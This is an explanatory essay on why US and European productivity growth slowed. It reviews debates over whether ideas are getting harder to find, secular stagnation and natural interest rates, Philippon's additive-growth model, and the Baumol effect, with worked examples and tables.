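They also find signs of the same wave in Europe. In France and Germany, TFP grew faster in 1995–2007 than in 1980–95. Economists have often written that Europe missed the computing boom because growth in output per hour slowed in both countries after 1995, but that slowdown occurred because investment or improvements in workforce skill contributed less. If a shared technology had raised TFP growth and its effect had then faded, one would expect TFP growth to rise and then slow in both Europe and the United States, as it did.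 The evidence is shaky, though, because the European figures before and after 1995 come from different editions of the database.

The timing of the American slowdown is also a problem for some versions of the pessimists' case. Goldin and colleagues argue that any proposed cause must have changed in or before 2004–05. A gradual exhaustion of ideas does not by itself explain such a sudden drop. Fernald and colleagues therefore propose that ideas had been getting harder to find for decades, but that a computing boom hid this for about ten years. They add that the boom may have contributed to its own end by reducing firms' incentives to innovate.

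Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, extends this view to AI. A search engine replaced a trip to the library and returned the same information, so the time saved was a clear gain. AI produces drafts and code that can be wrong in plausible ways, and Frey argues that checking them takes up much of the time they save. One of Frey's main pieces of evidence is a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. Those tools dated from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since, so the trial is weak evidence of how long it takes to check AI's work now.

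### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Gordon and Cowen rely largely on history. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how much progress each unit of research yields. They start from an identity:

**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. One way to count researchers is to divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers. The result, called the effective number of researchers, is the number that the money could have hired.

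Computer chips are their best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. If the number in 1971 is set to 1, the calculation runs:

- 1971: research productivity = 35 ÷ 1 = 35
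- 2014: research productivity = 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9

An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is a decline of about 6.7 percent a year (ln(18) ÷ 43), which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Chips kept improving as fast as before only because the industry kept spending more to improve them.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for the whole economy and for several crops and diseases. The table gives ranges because they counted the research in more than one way. For crops, the lower figure includes work on protecting plants from pests and weeds. For diseases, they counted either scientific publications or clinical trials.

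| Area | Years | Measure of progress | Fall in research productivity, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | TFP growth | 5.1 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 6.8 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 6.2–9.9 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 4.4–7.3 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 0.6–5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 6.1–10.1 |
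| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 3.7–7.2 |

Crop yields grew about 1.5 percent a year throughout, but research aimed at raising them increased between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Cotton is an exception under the broader count, because its research productivity rose slightly. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

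For the whole economy, research productivity in this sense is TFP growth divided by research effort, so anything that lowers TFP growth, such as a worse allocation of workers among firms, looks like a fall in research productivity. The chip and crop figures partly avoid this problem because they measure physical results.

### Growth that cannot be repeated

Charles Jones of Stanford University, one of the paper's four authors, has worked out what falling research productivity implies for the past and future of growth. In Jones's model the growth rate of ideas depends on the number of researchers and on the stock of ideas already found:

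**growth rate of ideas = constant × researchers ÷ (stock of ideas)^β**

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep ideas growing at a constant rate indefinitely. If β is positive, each discovery makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, and the number of researchers must grow β times as fast as ideas to keep the growth rate constant. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy, so for ideas to grow 1 percent a year, the number of researchers must grow about 3 percent a year.

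The number of researchers can grow that fast for a long time if a rising share of people go into research, but the share cannot exceed 100 percent. In the long run, their number can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grows 1 percent a year, ideas will eventually grow by about a third of a percent a year.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones uses this reasoning to divide up American growth since the 1950s, when GDP per person rose about 2 percent a year. The contributions, in percentage points, are roughly:

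- 0.5 from a better-educated workforce
- 0.2 from a larger share of the population having jobs
- 0.3 from a better allocation of people and capital
- 0.7 from a rising share of people working in research
- 0.3 from population growth, which also increases the number of researchers

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely, and only while the population grows. The changes behind the other 1.7 points must eventually stop. Jones had reached a similar result in an earlier paper covering 1950–93, which Cowen used as evidence for the great stagnation. Pessimists can use this accounting to argue that growth stayed steady for so long because Americans studied longer and put more people into research, which offset the decline in what each researcher produced.

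The accounting does not show when these temporary sources of growth will end. Researchers are still a small share of the workforce, and China and India could supply many more. A more skilled workforce was still adding to American growth in 2025. The split between the last two items also depends on β, which Jones takes from TFP data, so misreading the TFP slowdown would distort the split. If machines could do the research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the size of the population.

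### Disputes over how to count researchers and ideas

Critics of Bloom and colleagues object first to the count of researchers. Official R&D figures omit much of the tinkering once done in workshops and on factory floors, and firms may now classify some work as research that they used to call something else. Either would make the rise in research effort look larger than it was. But only a very large error would overturn the result. If the figures omitted half of all chip research in 1971 and none in 2014, effort would still have risen ninefold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same.

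Duplicated effort is a more serious complication. When 18 teams replace one, several may chase the same discovery, so together they may produce much less than 18 times the useful work. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.75, a common choice, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as about an 8.7-fold rise, and research productivity in chips falls about 5 percent a year instead of 6.7. A smaller power makes the fall slower, but it disappears only at a power of zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing.

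The average researcher may also have become less able. If the most talented people were already in research in 1970, later expansion would have drawn in less talented ones. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this, because a researcher who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. The correction is incomplete if pay does not track research talent closely. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by the economists Ekerdt and Wu in which this selection lowers research productivity only temporarily.

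Even if the measured decline in research productivity is accurate, future growth depends on its cause. If duplicated work or weaker recruits caused the whole decline, research productivity would stop falling once the research workforce stopped expanding, and a fixed number of researchers could keep growth steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, growth would keep slowing with a fixed number of researchers. The identity that Bloom and colleagues use cannot distinguish between these explanations.

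A different criticism concerns the definition of an idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the chip result assumes each idea increases the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. They calculate that the number of transistors added per year was about 1.16 million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, then 18 times as many researchers were producing 1.16 million times as many ideas, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

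Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience, and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the relevant question in a dispute about growth rates, and the chip data show that it is getting harder, because the same percentage gain now takes far more research. The data do not show that inventors are running out of ideas in the everyday sense.

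The medical results are easier to challenge because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there in years of life saved instead of percentage growth, arguing that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that the rise in American life expectancy slowed from 0.38 years per year between 1900 and 1949 to 0.18 between 1950 and 2010. They add that the risk of death climbs steeply with age, so each extra year of life should take more ideas than the last. Using a definition that allows for this, they find that medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

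Guzey and colleagues also doubt that studies of single technologies can settle the question. Someone who studied vacuum tubes in 1940 might have found steeply diminishing returns without anticipating the transistor. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rely instead on figures for the whole economy, where new technologies should offset the decline of old ones. Those figures also show research productivity falling, but they depend on TFP, which reflects other things besides technology.

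### Measuring ideas without using growth

A more direct test is to count ideas separately from growth. Fort and colleagues did this by linking patents to census records of all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that R&D spending and growth diverged. Real spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of R&D rose, and so did breakthrough patents per dollar. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if its text differed from that of earlier patents and resembled that of later ones.

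Earlier studies found a fall in patents per researcher, and Fort and colleagues can explain part of the difference. Patents per dollar did fall among companies listed on the stock market, but those companies' share of patents shrank from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent as invention moved towards information and professional services. Research limited to listed firms or manufacturers therefore missed a growing part of American invention.

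Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on R&D tended to obtain about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 4.8 percent. Sales per worker also grew faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, and this link did not weaken. However, the growth in sales per worker common to all patenting firms, regardless of their own patents, fell.

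This is the best evidence against the claim that research itself has become less fruitful, but it does not rule out a slowdown in technological progress. Patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth might not be patented. Fort and colleagues also suggest that common growth may have fallen partly because firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, each firm's research benefits that firm as much as ever but adds less to the productivity of the whole economy.

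Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find something similar in manufacturing. They ask why companies would keep raising their research budgets if research productivity were falling 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private firms. Using census data for 1976–2018, they calculate that the return on an extra dollar of R&D has roughly doubled since the 1970s. They argue that rivals now replace inventions sooner, so a firm needs a higher return from each invention while it lasts. For example, VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program, appeared in 1979 and lost its lead to Lotus after 1983. When one product displaces another, the winning firm gains much more than the economy does, so private returns to research can be high even when aggregate growth is slow.

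Others blame the markets in which firms sell their inventions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that good ideas are as common as ever but that firms with them no longer gain enough market share. It draws on work by Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within American firms grew about as fast as before while less productive firms gained ground on more productive ones. The essay also cites a 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper, which found that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen even as breakthroughs have become more common. Weaker competition probably doesn't explain all of the American slowdown, since Goldin and colleagues estimate that slower gains from resources moving to better firms account for only about a quarter of it.

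### Disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in the character of discoveries. Their *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), published in *Nature*, covers 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They call a work disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it was built on, as if it had made its predecessors unnecessary. Their index takes the later works that cite either the paper or its references:

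**disruption = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its references) ÷ all these later works**

Suppose ten later works cite a paper, its references, or both. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than three quarters for patents between 1980 and 2010. The yearly number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, while the total number of papers and patents grew enormously. This resembles the chip result, in which a much larger effort produced a steady flow of important advances.

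*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) disputes the decline in disruptiveness scores. If a database records no references for a paper, the paper automatically scores 1, the maximum, once it is cited, because no later work can be recorded as citing its references. Many of these papers do have references that the database missed. This happens more often with older papers, so the early averages include many false maximum scores. Holst and colleagues report that most of the decline disappears when they remove these papers.

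Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after these works are excluded, even when they use their critics' data and statistical model. The two sides now disagree mainly about the size of the decline, which is hard to settle because reference lists have grown longer. An author who cites 60 works is more likely than one who cites 15 to include both a paper and something that paper relied on, which lowers the paper's score even if its discovery was just as original.

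## The view that weak demand slowed growth

Growth can also slow because people and firms spend too little to keep everyone at work, even if inventors are as productive as ever. "Secular stagnation" originally meant a lasting ("secular") shortage of demand, but many writers now use the phrase for any long slowdown. In a British Academy lecture, O'Rourke distinguishes this original meaning from Cowen's argument that technological progress has slowed. O'Rourke adds that the theory was always partly policy advice, since it holds that demand stays weak unless governments act.

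### From Hansen to Summers

The American economist Alvin Hansen set out the theory in an address in December 1938, after most of a decade of depression. *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), the published version, describes "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and leave many people without work. Households do not spend all they earn. Unless firms spend enough on buildings and equipment to make up the difference, some output goes unsold and workers lose their jobs.

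Hansen named three reasons for firms to invest: new territory, population growth and invention. Little territory remained to settle. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing only half as fast in the 1930s. By Hansen's rough estimate, population growth had accounted for about 60 percent of American capital formation in the late nineteenth century, because more people need more houses, water mains and factories. That left invention, but no new industry as large as railways or cars had appeared in the 1930s, so Hansen wanted technology to advance faster.

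Hansen argues that a lack of great inventions causes unemployment by leaving firms with too little to invest in, while Gordon argues that it limits what an economy can produce even when everyone has a job.

Births and productivity growth both rose after the Second World War, and economists largely forgot the theory. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it at an IMF conference in November 2013. Backhouse and Boianovsky's *Secular stagnation* recounts that Summers was puzzled that a huge expansion of credit before 2008 had not overheated the economy, and that there was no upturn once the financial crisis was over. A few months later, his *U.S. Economic Prospects* (2014) argued that rich countries were finding it hard to combine adequate growth, full use of capacity and financial stability.

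### Why interest rates may not fall far enough

The natural rate of interest is the real interest rate at which the economy runs at full capacity with stable inflation. Economists call it r* ("r-star"). A real interest rate is the ordinary, or nominal, rate minus expected inflation.

If people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates should fall, which discourages saving and encourages investment until the two match. But rates can fall only so far, as Summers explained in Harvard Magazine's *Larry Summers reflects on matters economic, educational, and political*. Savers can hold cash, which pays zero, so a central bank cannot push nominal rates far below zero.

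Suppose the natural rate is −2 percent and people expect inflation of 1 percent. The central bank would need a nominal rate of −1 percent. If it can't cut the nominal rate below zero, the real rate is −1 percent, which is one percentage point too high. Firms then invest less than people would save at full employment. Sales fall, firms cut jobs, and incomes shrink until people save only as much as firms invest. If the slump also lowers expected inflation to 0.5 percent, the real rate rises to −0.5 percent, which is 1.5 points too high.

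Interest rates did fall a long way. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, uses a model of the advanced economies to estimate that changes since 1970 have lowered the natural rate by about 5 percentage points. Summers (2015), in *Demand Side Secular Stagnation*, points out that the American ten-year rate had fallen by a percentage point since the 2013 speech, even though unemployment had also fallen and interest rates usually rise in a recovery.

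However, falling interest rates do not show that weak demand came first. In Rachel's model, slower growth and an ageing population are important causes of the fall in rates. People who expect their incomes to grow slowly save more, and firms that expect slow growth need less new equipment. A technological slowdown could therefore cause secular stagnation.

### How weak demand could lower productivity

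Weak demand leaves people out of work, but it does not necessarily lower the output per hour of those who still have jobs. The theory explains slow productivity growth by how firms respond to weak demand. Firms with idle machines put off buying new ones, which slows capital deepening. They may also cut research and delay adopting new methods, which slows TFP growth. Economists call such lasting damage hysteresis. Storm (2019), in *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, criticizes other economists for treating slow productivity growth as purely a supply problem.

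A 2019 model by Anzoategui, Comin, Gertler and Martinez shows how this could work. In the model, research and technology adoption respond to the state of the economy, so a financial shock can reduce TFP for a long time. When the four economists fitted the model to American data, they found that the Great Recession of 2007–09 played an important part in slowing productivity growth, but that a slowdown had already begun. Fernald and colleagues, who review the model, are cautious about the result because a model of this type always fits the data perfectly, so the finding may come from its assumptions.

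A single slump can also lower TFP by only a limited amount. If TFP normally grows 1 percent a year and firms permanently miss two years' worth of new methods, TFP ends up about 2 percent below its old path and then grows at the old rate. To hold growth down for over a decade, demand has to stay weak for most of that time. Summers's theory allows for such prolonged weakness, but a theory based only on the 2008 crisis does not.

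Studies of earlier recessions find lasting damage to employment more often than to productivity. In 2018 Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist, published a study of 22 advanced countries over 50 years. He looked at periods when central banks brought inflation down, because recessions at such times come from weak demand. Unemployment was still higher up to 14 years later, but he found little sign of a lasting loss of productivity, and some estimated effects on productivity were positive. Furceri and colleagues studied deep recessions in 18 advanced economies between 1970 and 2014. Output, employment and capital stayed low for years, but output per worker and TFP within industries did not.

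The main exception is a 2020 study by Jordà and colleagues of 17 advanced economies since 1890. They found that tighter monetary policy had long-lasting effects on TFP and capital but little effect on hours worked. Fernald and colleagues, who review all these studies, say it is unclear why this result differs from most others. IMF economists found evidence that the 2008 crisis reduced TFP growth in some countries, partly because firms short of money cut their investment in intangible capital. They too found that TFP growth was already slowing before the crisis.

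### Testing the theory against timing and inflation

Both weak demand and slow technological progress would lower interest rates, so low rates cannot show which of them slowed growth. Inflation is a better test. If slow technological progress is the cause, as Gordon argues, the economy can be at full capacity while growing slowly, and extra spending will soon raise prices. If demand is too weak, inflation should stay below target even with interest rates close to zero, and extra spending should raise output before it raises prices.

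The years after 2008 fit the weak-demand view fairly well. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept its interest rate near zero for seven years, and inflation was mostly below its 2 percent target. But the recovery in employment did not restore productivity growth. By the end of 2019 unemployment had fallen to about 3.5 percent, while Gordon and Sayed's trend growth rate for output per hour was still very low.

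The timing of the slowdown is a bigger problem. Fernald and colleagues cite statistical tests that date the American slowdown to between the end of 2004 and early 2006. TFP grew even more slowly from then until the end of 2007 than over the following twelve years. Summers could reply that demand was already weak and the credit bubble was hiding it. But American unemployment averaged about 4.6 percent in both 2006 and 2007. If the bubble was creating enough demand to keep people employed, it should also have given firms reason to invest and adopt new methods. The slowdown after 1973 fits the theory even less well, because inflation was high for the rest of that decade.

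Since 2021, inflation in the United States has been too high rather than too low. By August 2026 it had been above target for 65 months in a row, Li reports, and in July it was 3.7 percent. On 16 September the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75–4 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). Investors expected another increase in December. By November, policymakers were debating whether it should be a quarter or half a point, Fitzgerald reported in *Hot US inflation report seals Federal Reserve rate increase* (2026).

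Some of this inflation comes from supply problems. Energy, food and other goods added about 1.2 percentage points to inflation in July 2026, compared with an average of zero in 2016–19. Services other than housing and energy added 2.0 points, up from 1.1, which is harder to explain by supply problems alone. Persistent inflation and rising interest rates are together strong evidence that the United States no longer has a shortage of demand, but they do not rule out a shortage in the 2010s. Governments borrowed and spent heavily during and after the pandemic, which is the kind of remedy the theory recommends. Summers warned in early 2021 that the latest American spending package, worth $1.9 trillion, would overheat the economy.

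If weak demand had been holding productivity back, productivity growth should have risen once demand recovered. Output per hour has grown faster since 2023, mainly because the contribution of investment and higher utilization nearly doubled, to 1.3 points a year, while TFP growth hardly rose. This fits the idea that weak demand had held back investment, but gives little support to the idea that it had held back technology. Three and a half years is a short period, though, and the investment may have had other causes, including AI.

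### The natural rate since the pandemic

Secular stagnation requires a very low natural rate, so a lasting rise in that rate would make secular stagnation less likely to return. Economists can't observe the natural rate directly, so the New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* estimates it from GDP, inflation and the Fed's interest rate. If interest rates fall and inflation stays stable, for example, the natural rate has probably fallen too. Other economists use bond prices, which reflect the interest rates investors expect.

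The table below gives estimates of real rates, in percent. The first is from the New York Fed's model, as reported in Metrobank's *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate*. The next two are from *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026), on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The last two subtract the 2 percent inflation target from nominal rates of 3 and 4.5 percent, which Smith's *Larry Summers' new chart sounds the inflation alarm* (2026) attributes to the Fed and Summers, respectively.

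| Estimate | Area | Date | Natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed model | United States | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.65 |
| Liberty Street Economics | United States | 2024 | 0.46 |
| Liberty Street Economics | Advanced economies | 2024 | 0.31 |
| Rachel | Advanced economies | 2025 | 0 to 1.2 |
| The Fed | United States | April 2026 | About 1 |
| Summers | United States | April 2026 | About 2.5 |

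Differences this large affect policy. In August 2026, when the Fed's rate was still 3.50–3.75 percent, its officials' long-run estimates implied that this rate was slightly restraining the economy. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) describes a medium-run estimate from the San Francisco Fed that implied the same rate was stimulating it.

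The direction of change in the natural rate is clearer than its level. The *Liberty Street* estimates show the American rate falling by about 3.3 points between 1990 and 2019, then rising by about 1.1 points by 2024. Their 95 percent range for its level in 2024 runs from about −1.5 to above 2 percent, so it could still have been negative. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reports smaller increases of a quarter to half a point between 2019 and 2024, using estimates made with the data available at the time.

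The cause of the rise in the natural rate is uncertain. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested the common explanation that investors expect more government borrowing. They added up the changes in estimates based on bond prices over the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news from 2020 to 2025. The total was only about a fifth of the rise. News about AI and the Fed's meetings did not explain the rest, and they call the rise a puzzle. The *Liberty Street* economists attribute a third to a half of the rise to a weaker preference for safe government bonds, though that estimate is imprecise. Such a shift would raise the natural rate without any change in technology.

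Summers now expects a higher natural rate of interest than he did before, according to Angeloni (2025) in *The End of Secular Stagnation*. In an interview (Brunnermeier and Summers 2025), Summers also said that AI had probably begun a new era of progress. But he thought that ordinary life had changed far less over the past 70 years than during the life of a grandmother who died in 1973. Summers, who revived the demand theory, therefore also accepts something close to Gordon's view of technology.

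Blanchard argued in early 2023 that secular stagnation was not over and that real rates would probably fall again once inflation was under control. New York Fed economists writing in Liberty Street Economics (2025) found that bond prices did not improve on their models' predictions of future real rates, and similarly concluded that it was too early to declare the era of low natural rates over.

### What weak demand would mean for technology

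The evidence supports only a modest role for weak demand in the US productivity slowdown. Goldin and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the slowdown to the financial crisis's effect on investment, and even that is probably an upper estimate. Weak demand is a more convincing explanation for the lost jobs and postponed investment after 2008 than for the fall in TFP growth, which began earlier and has reversed only slightly since demand recovered. If weak demand had caused the whole slowdown, the available technology could have kept improving at its old pace while firms put off using it. Slow TFP growth would then be poor evidence about invention, and several years of strong demand could recover much of the lost ground.

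## The view that progress has been steady and other forces lowered the growth rate

Growth can slow even if inventors are as productive as ever and firms have plenty of customers. A constant yearly gain becomes a smaller percentage as the total grows. Spending may shift towards activities where productivity has always risen slowly. A smaller share of the population may work, which lowers growth in GDP per person without changing what an hour of work produces.

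### Constant steps instead of constant percentages

Most growth theory assumes that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant percentage each year:

**TFP after n years = TFP today × (1 + growth rate)ⁿ**

Philippon argues that it rises by a constant amount:

**TFP after n years = TFP today + (n × yearly gain)**

Suppose TFP stands at 100 and gains 2 points a year. It grows 2 percent in the first year. After 50 years it reaches 200, and a gain of 2 points is then only 1 percent. An economist who had expected 2 percent annual growth to continue would have forecast 269, so the result would look like a severe slowdown, although TFP gained as many points in the last year as in the first.

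Philippon writes, "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." For growth to continue at a constant percentage, each discovery must keep making later ones easier. A better microscope may lead to new medicines, but the medicines don't help anyone build a still better microscope. Philippon also considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electricity, had come 20 years earlier. If growth compounds, American TFP would now be 58 percent higher and output per hour twice as high, which he finds implausible. If growth instead adds a constant amount each year, TFP would be only about 10 percent higher.

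A short record is not enough to tell the two models apart, because their forecasts stay close for years. In the example above, they are 120 and 122 after ten years. Philippon therefore used data for 23 countries, most of them rich, from 1890 to 2019. For each year he estimated the trend from earlier years only, forecast TFP ten years ahead under each model, and compared the forecasts with the outcome. The forecasts with constant steps had smaller errors in all 23 countries. For the United States, the typical error was 8.6 percent of average TFP with constant steps and 10.7 percent with constant percentages. For forecasts 20 years ahead, the errors were 14.5 and 20.9 percent.

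Callum Jones and colleagues ran a Bayesian version of this test on American data up to 2022. They gave the constant-steps model an initial weight of only 10 percent and adjusted it as each ten-year forecast could be checked against the data. The weight stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rose to almost 100 percent, apart from a dip in the 2000s. So when economists settled on constant percentages in the 1950s, the data could not yet show which model was better.

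By Philippon's standard, technological progress has slowed in the euro area and Japan but not in the United States. He measures each region's yearly gain as a percentage of American TFP in 1947. The American gain rose slightly, from 2.3 in 1947–90 to 2.7 in 1991–2019. The euro area's fell from 3.7 to 1.6 and Japan's from 2.9 to 1.2, larger declines than he would expect from the end of catch-up growth. Denmark's gain held steady and Sweden's rose. These differences between rich countries suggest local causes rather than a worldwide shortage of ideas.

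### When the steps changed size

A single straight line cannot describe several centuries of growth. Extending the American line for 1890–1933 backwards would put TFP at zero in about 1831. Philippon therefore lets the yearly gain jump occasionally. The table shows the gain in each period as a percentage of TFP at the start of that period.

| Country | Period | Yearly gain, percent of starting TFP |
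|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1650–1830 | 0.35 |
| Britain | 1830–1914 | 0.8 |
| United States | 1890–1933 | 1.7 |
| United States | 1933–2019 | 3.3 |

The American jump came sometime between the late 1920s and the Second World War. The British figures are rougher because Philippon had no data on hours worked and inferred TFP from GDP per person, so longer working hours may explain some of the growth after 1650.

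These jumps make the model much easier to fit, because a chain of enough straight lines can follow almost any curve. A fair test therefore has to allow the rival model as many jumps. Using the American data, Jones and colleagues allowed two jumps in each model, and in another test they allowed two for constant percentages but only one for constant steps. Constant steps did better both times. This largely answers the objection for the period since 1890, but not for earlier centuries. In the British data for 1600–1914, Philippon's two models forecast about equally well, because a line and a curve look much alike when growth is slow.

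The model also leaves the jumps unexplained. Philippon suggests that the chance of a new jump is roughly 0.5 to 1 percent each year, which would mean one every 100 to 200 years. The Roots of Progress blog post *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds his evidence for the twentieth century compelling but argues that growth has sped up over the very long run. The jumps should therefore have become larger or more frequent, which a fixed yearly chance does not explain. The jumps in the table did become larger. In a 2026 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues describe American TFP growth as "conditionally additive". Under this narrower claim, TFP should next rise by about as much as it has in recent steps, whatever its level, but a new general-purpose technology could still change the size of the increase.

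Some of the model's success may come from how it treats the size of the swings in growth rather than from its trend. American TFP growth varied much more before the Second World War than after it, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percent compared with 1.5 percent, but the swings hardly changed in absolute amounts. A model with constant steps and constant absolute swings automatically fits this pattern, which may improve its result on a statistical test. But Jones and colleagues also compared forecasts from the trend alone, and constant steps still cut the average squared error by more than half.

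The evidence from other countries is weaker than the count of 23 suggests, because many of them were catching up with the United States for much of the period, and growth normally slows as the gap closes. They include Taiwan, Philippon's most striking case, where TFP rose about fivefold in nearly a straight line between 1955 and 2017.

In a blog post on Philippon's paper, Cowen also objected that the model fits TFP better than GDP, which until recently did seem to grow by a constant percentage. He questioned whether TFP means much, since firms may increasingly adopt new ideas through investment, which would make TFP growth look lower. The straight line also depends on counting the gains from a better-educated workforce in TFP, and Philippon accepts that growth could fall further if the country cannot repeat those gains.

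A rise of the same amount each year describes American TFP since the 1930s well, but it does not show that research is as productive as before. Many more researchers now produce a yearly gain of about the same size, and Philippon acknowledges that his model does not solve this puzzle.

### The Baumol effect

Growth can also slow because of what people buy. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Barbers' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay to keep people cutting hair, so haircuts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying haircuts anyway, a growing share of spending and work goes to an activity whose productivity barely rises. This drag on overall growth is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

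In a hypothetical economy with 100 hours of work, people always want equal numbers of goods and services. At first, an hour of work produces one good or one service. Productivity then rises 4 percent a year in goods but does not change in services.

| Year | Goods made per hour | Hours spent on goods | Hours spent on services | Output of each | Overall growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
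| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 1.3 |
| 36 | 4.1 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 |

The overall growth rate is 4 percent times the share of hours spent on goods. This rate falls by more than half in 36 years, although productivity growth stays the same in both goods and services. People also end up with more services, because making goods takes fewer hours and more workers can provide services instead.

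The size of the effect depends on how much productivity growth differs between industries and how much spending moves between them. *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) gives average TFP growth for 16 parts of the American private economy from 1950 to 2018. It was 2.1 percent a year in durable goods, such as cars and computers, and −0.3 percent in education and health. If 10 percent of the economy moved from durable goods to education and health, overall TFP growth would fall by about 0.24 percentage points. Output is hard to measure in many services, so the true gap may be smaller.

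Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, estimated that such shifts lowered American productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year over the second half of the twentieth century. This effect is substantial but less than half the size of the slowdown after 1973 or the one after the mid-2000s.

The shift between industries may reduce growth less in future. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2017), in *Unbalanced Growth Slowdown*, present this shift as an alternative to Gordon's account of the slowdown. Their later paper, *Structural Change within the Service Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease*, separates services with fast productivity growth from those with slow productivity growth. It concludes that the shift considerably reduced past growth but will have a limited effect from now on. Buyers can to some extent replace services whose productivity grows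 slowly with those whose productivity grows fast, so the slowest activities do not take over the economy. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2025), in *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change*, also expect the movement from goods to services to continue for two decades, but more slowly.

Foerster and colleagues tested the Baumol effect directly by recalculating past growth in private-sector GDP with each industry's share of the economy held constant, after removing the effect of the business cycle. If shifting shares caused the slowdown, it should mostly disappear in this calculation. All figures are in percent a year.

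| Period | Actual shares | Shares fixed at 1950–64 average | Shares fixed at 2004–18 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–66 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1967–83 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1984–2000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2001–18 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The slowdown remains whichever industry shares are used. With the shares of 1950–64, growth in the final period would have been even lower. The table therefore shows that most of the fall in GDP growth took place within industries. This does not refute Nordhaus, because the Baumol effect concerns productivity, while GDP growth also depends on the number of workers, and many service industries grew by hiring.

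Foerster and colleagues trace much of the fall in trend GDP growth to two industries. Construction accounts for about 1 percentage point of the decline between 1950 and 1980, and durable goods for almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018. These industries supply buildings and equipment to the rest of the economy, so slower progress in them makes investment more expensive everywhere. As a result, an industry's effect on GDP growth can be as much as three times its share of the economy. About three quarters of the long-run changes in growth came from causes specific to particular industries, and the rest from causes common to all.

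These findings only partly support the view that progress has been steady. Construction's poor record may reflect land use rules and bad measurement as much as a lack of invention. But trend TFP growth in durable goods fell by more than 5 percentage points after 2000. Durable goods include computers, so the fall fits Fernald's account of a fading computing boom better than it fits the Baumol effect, which requires each industry to maintain its own rate of productivity growth.

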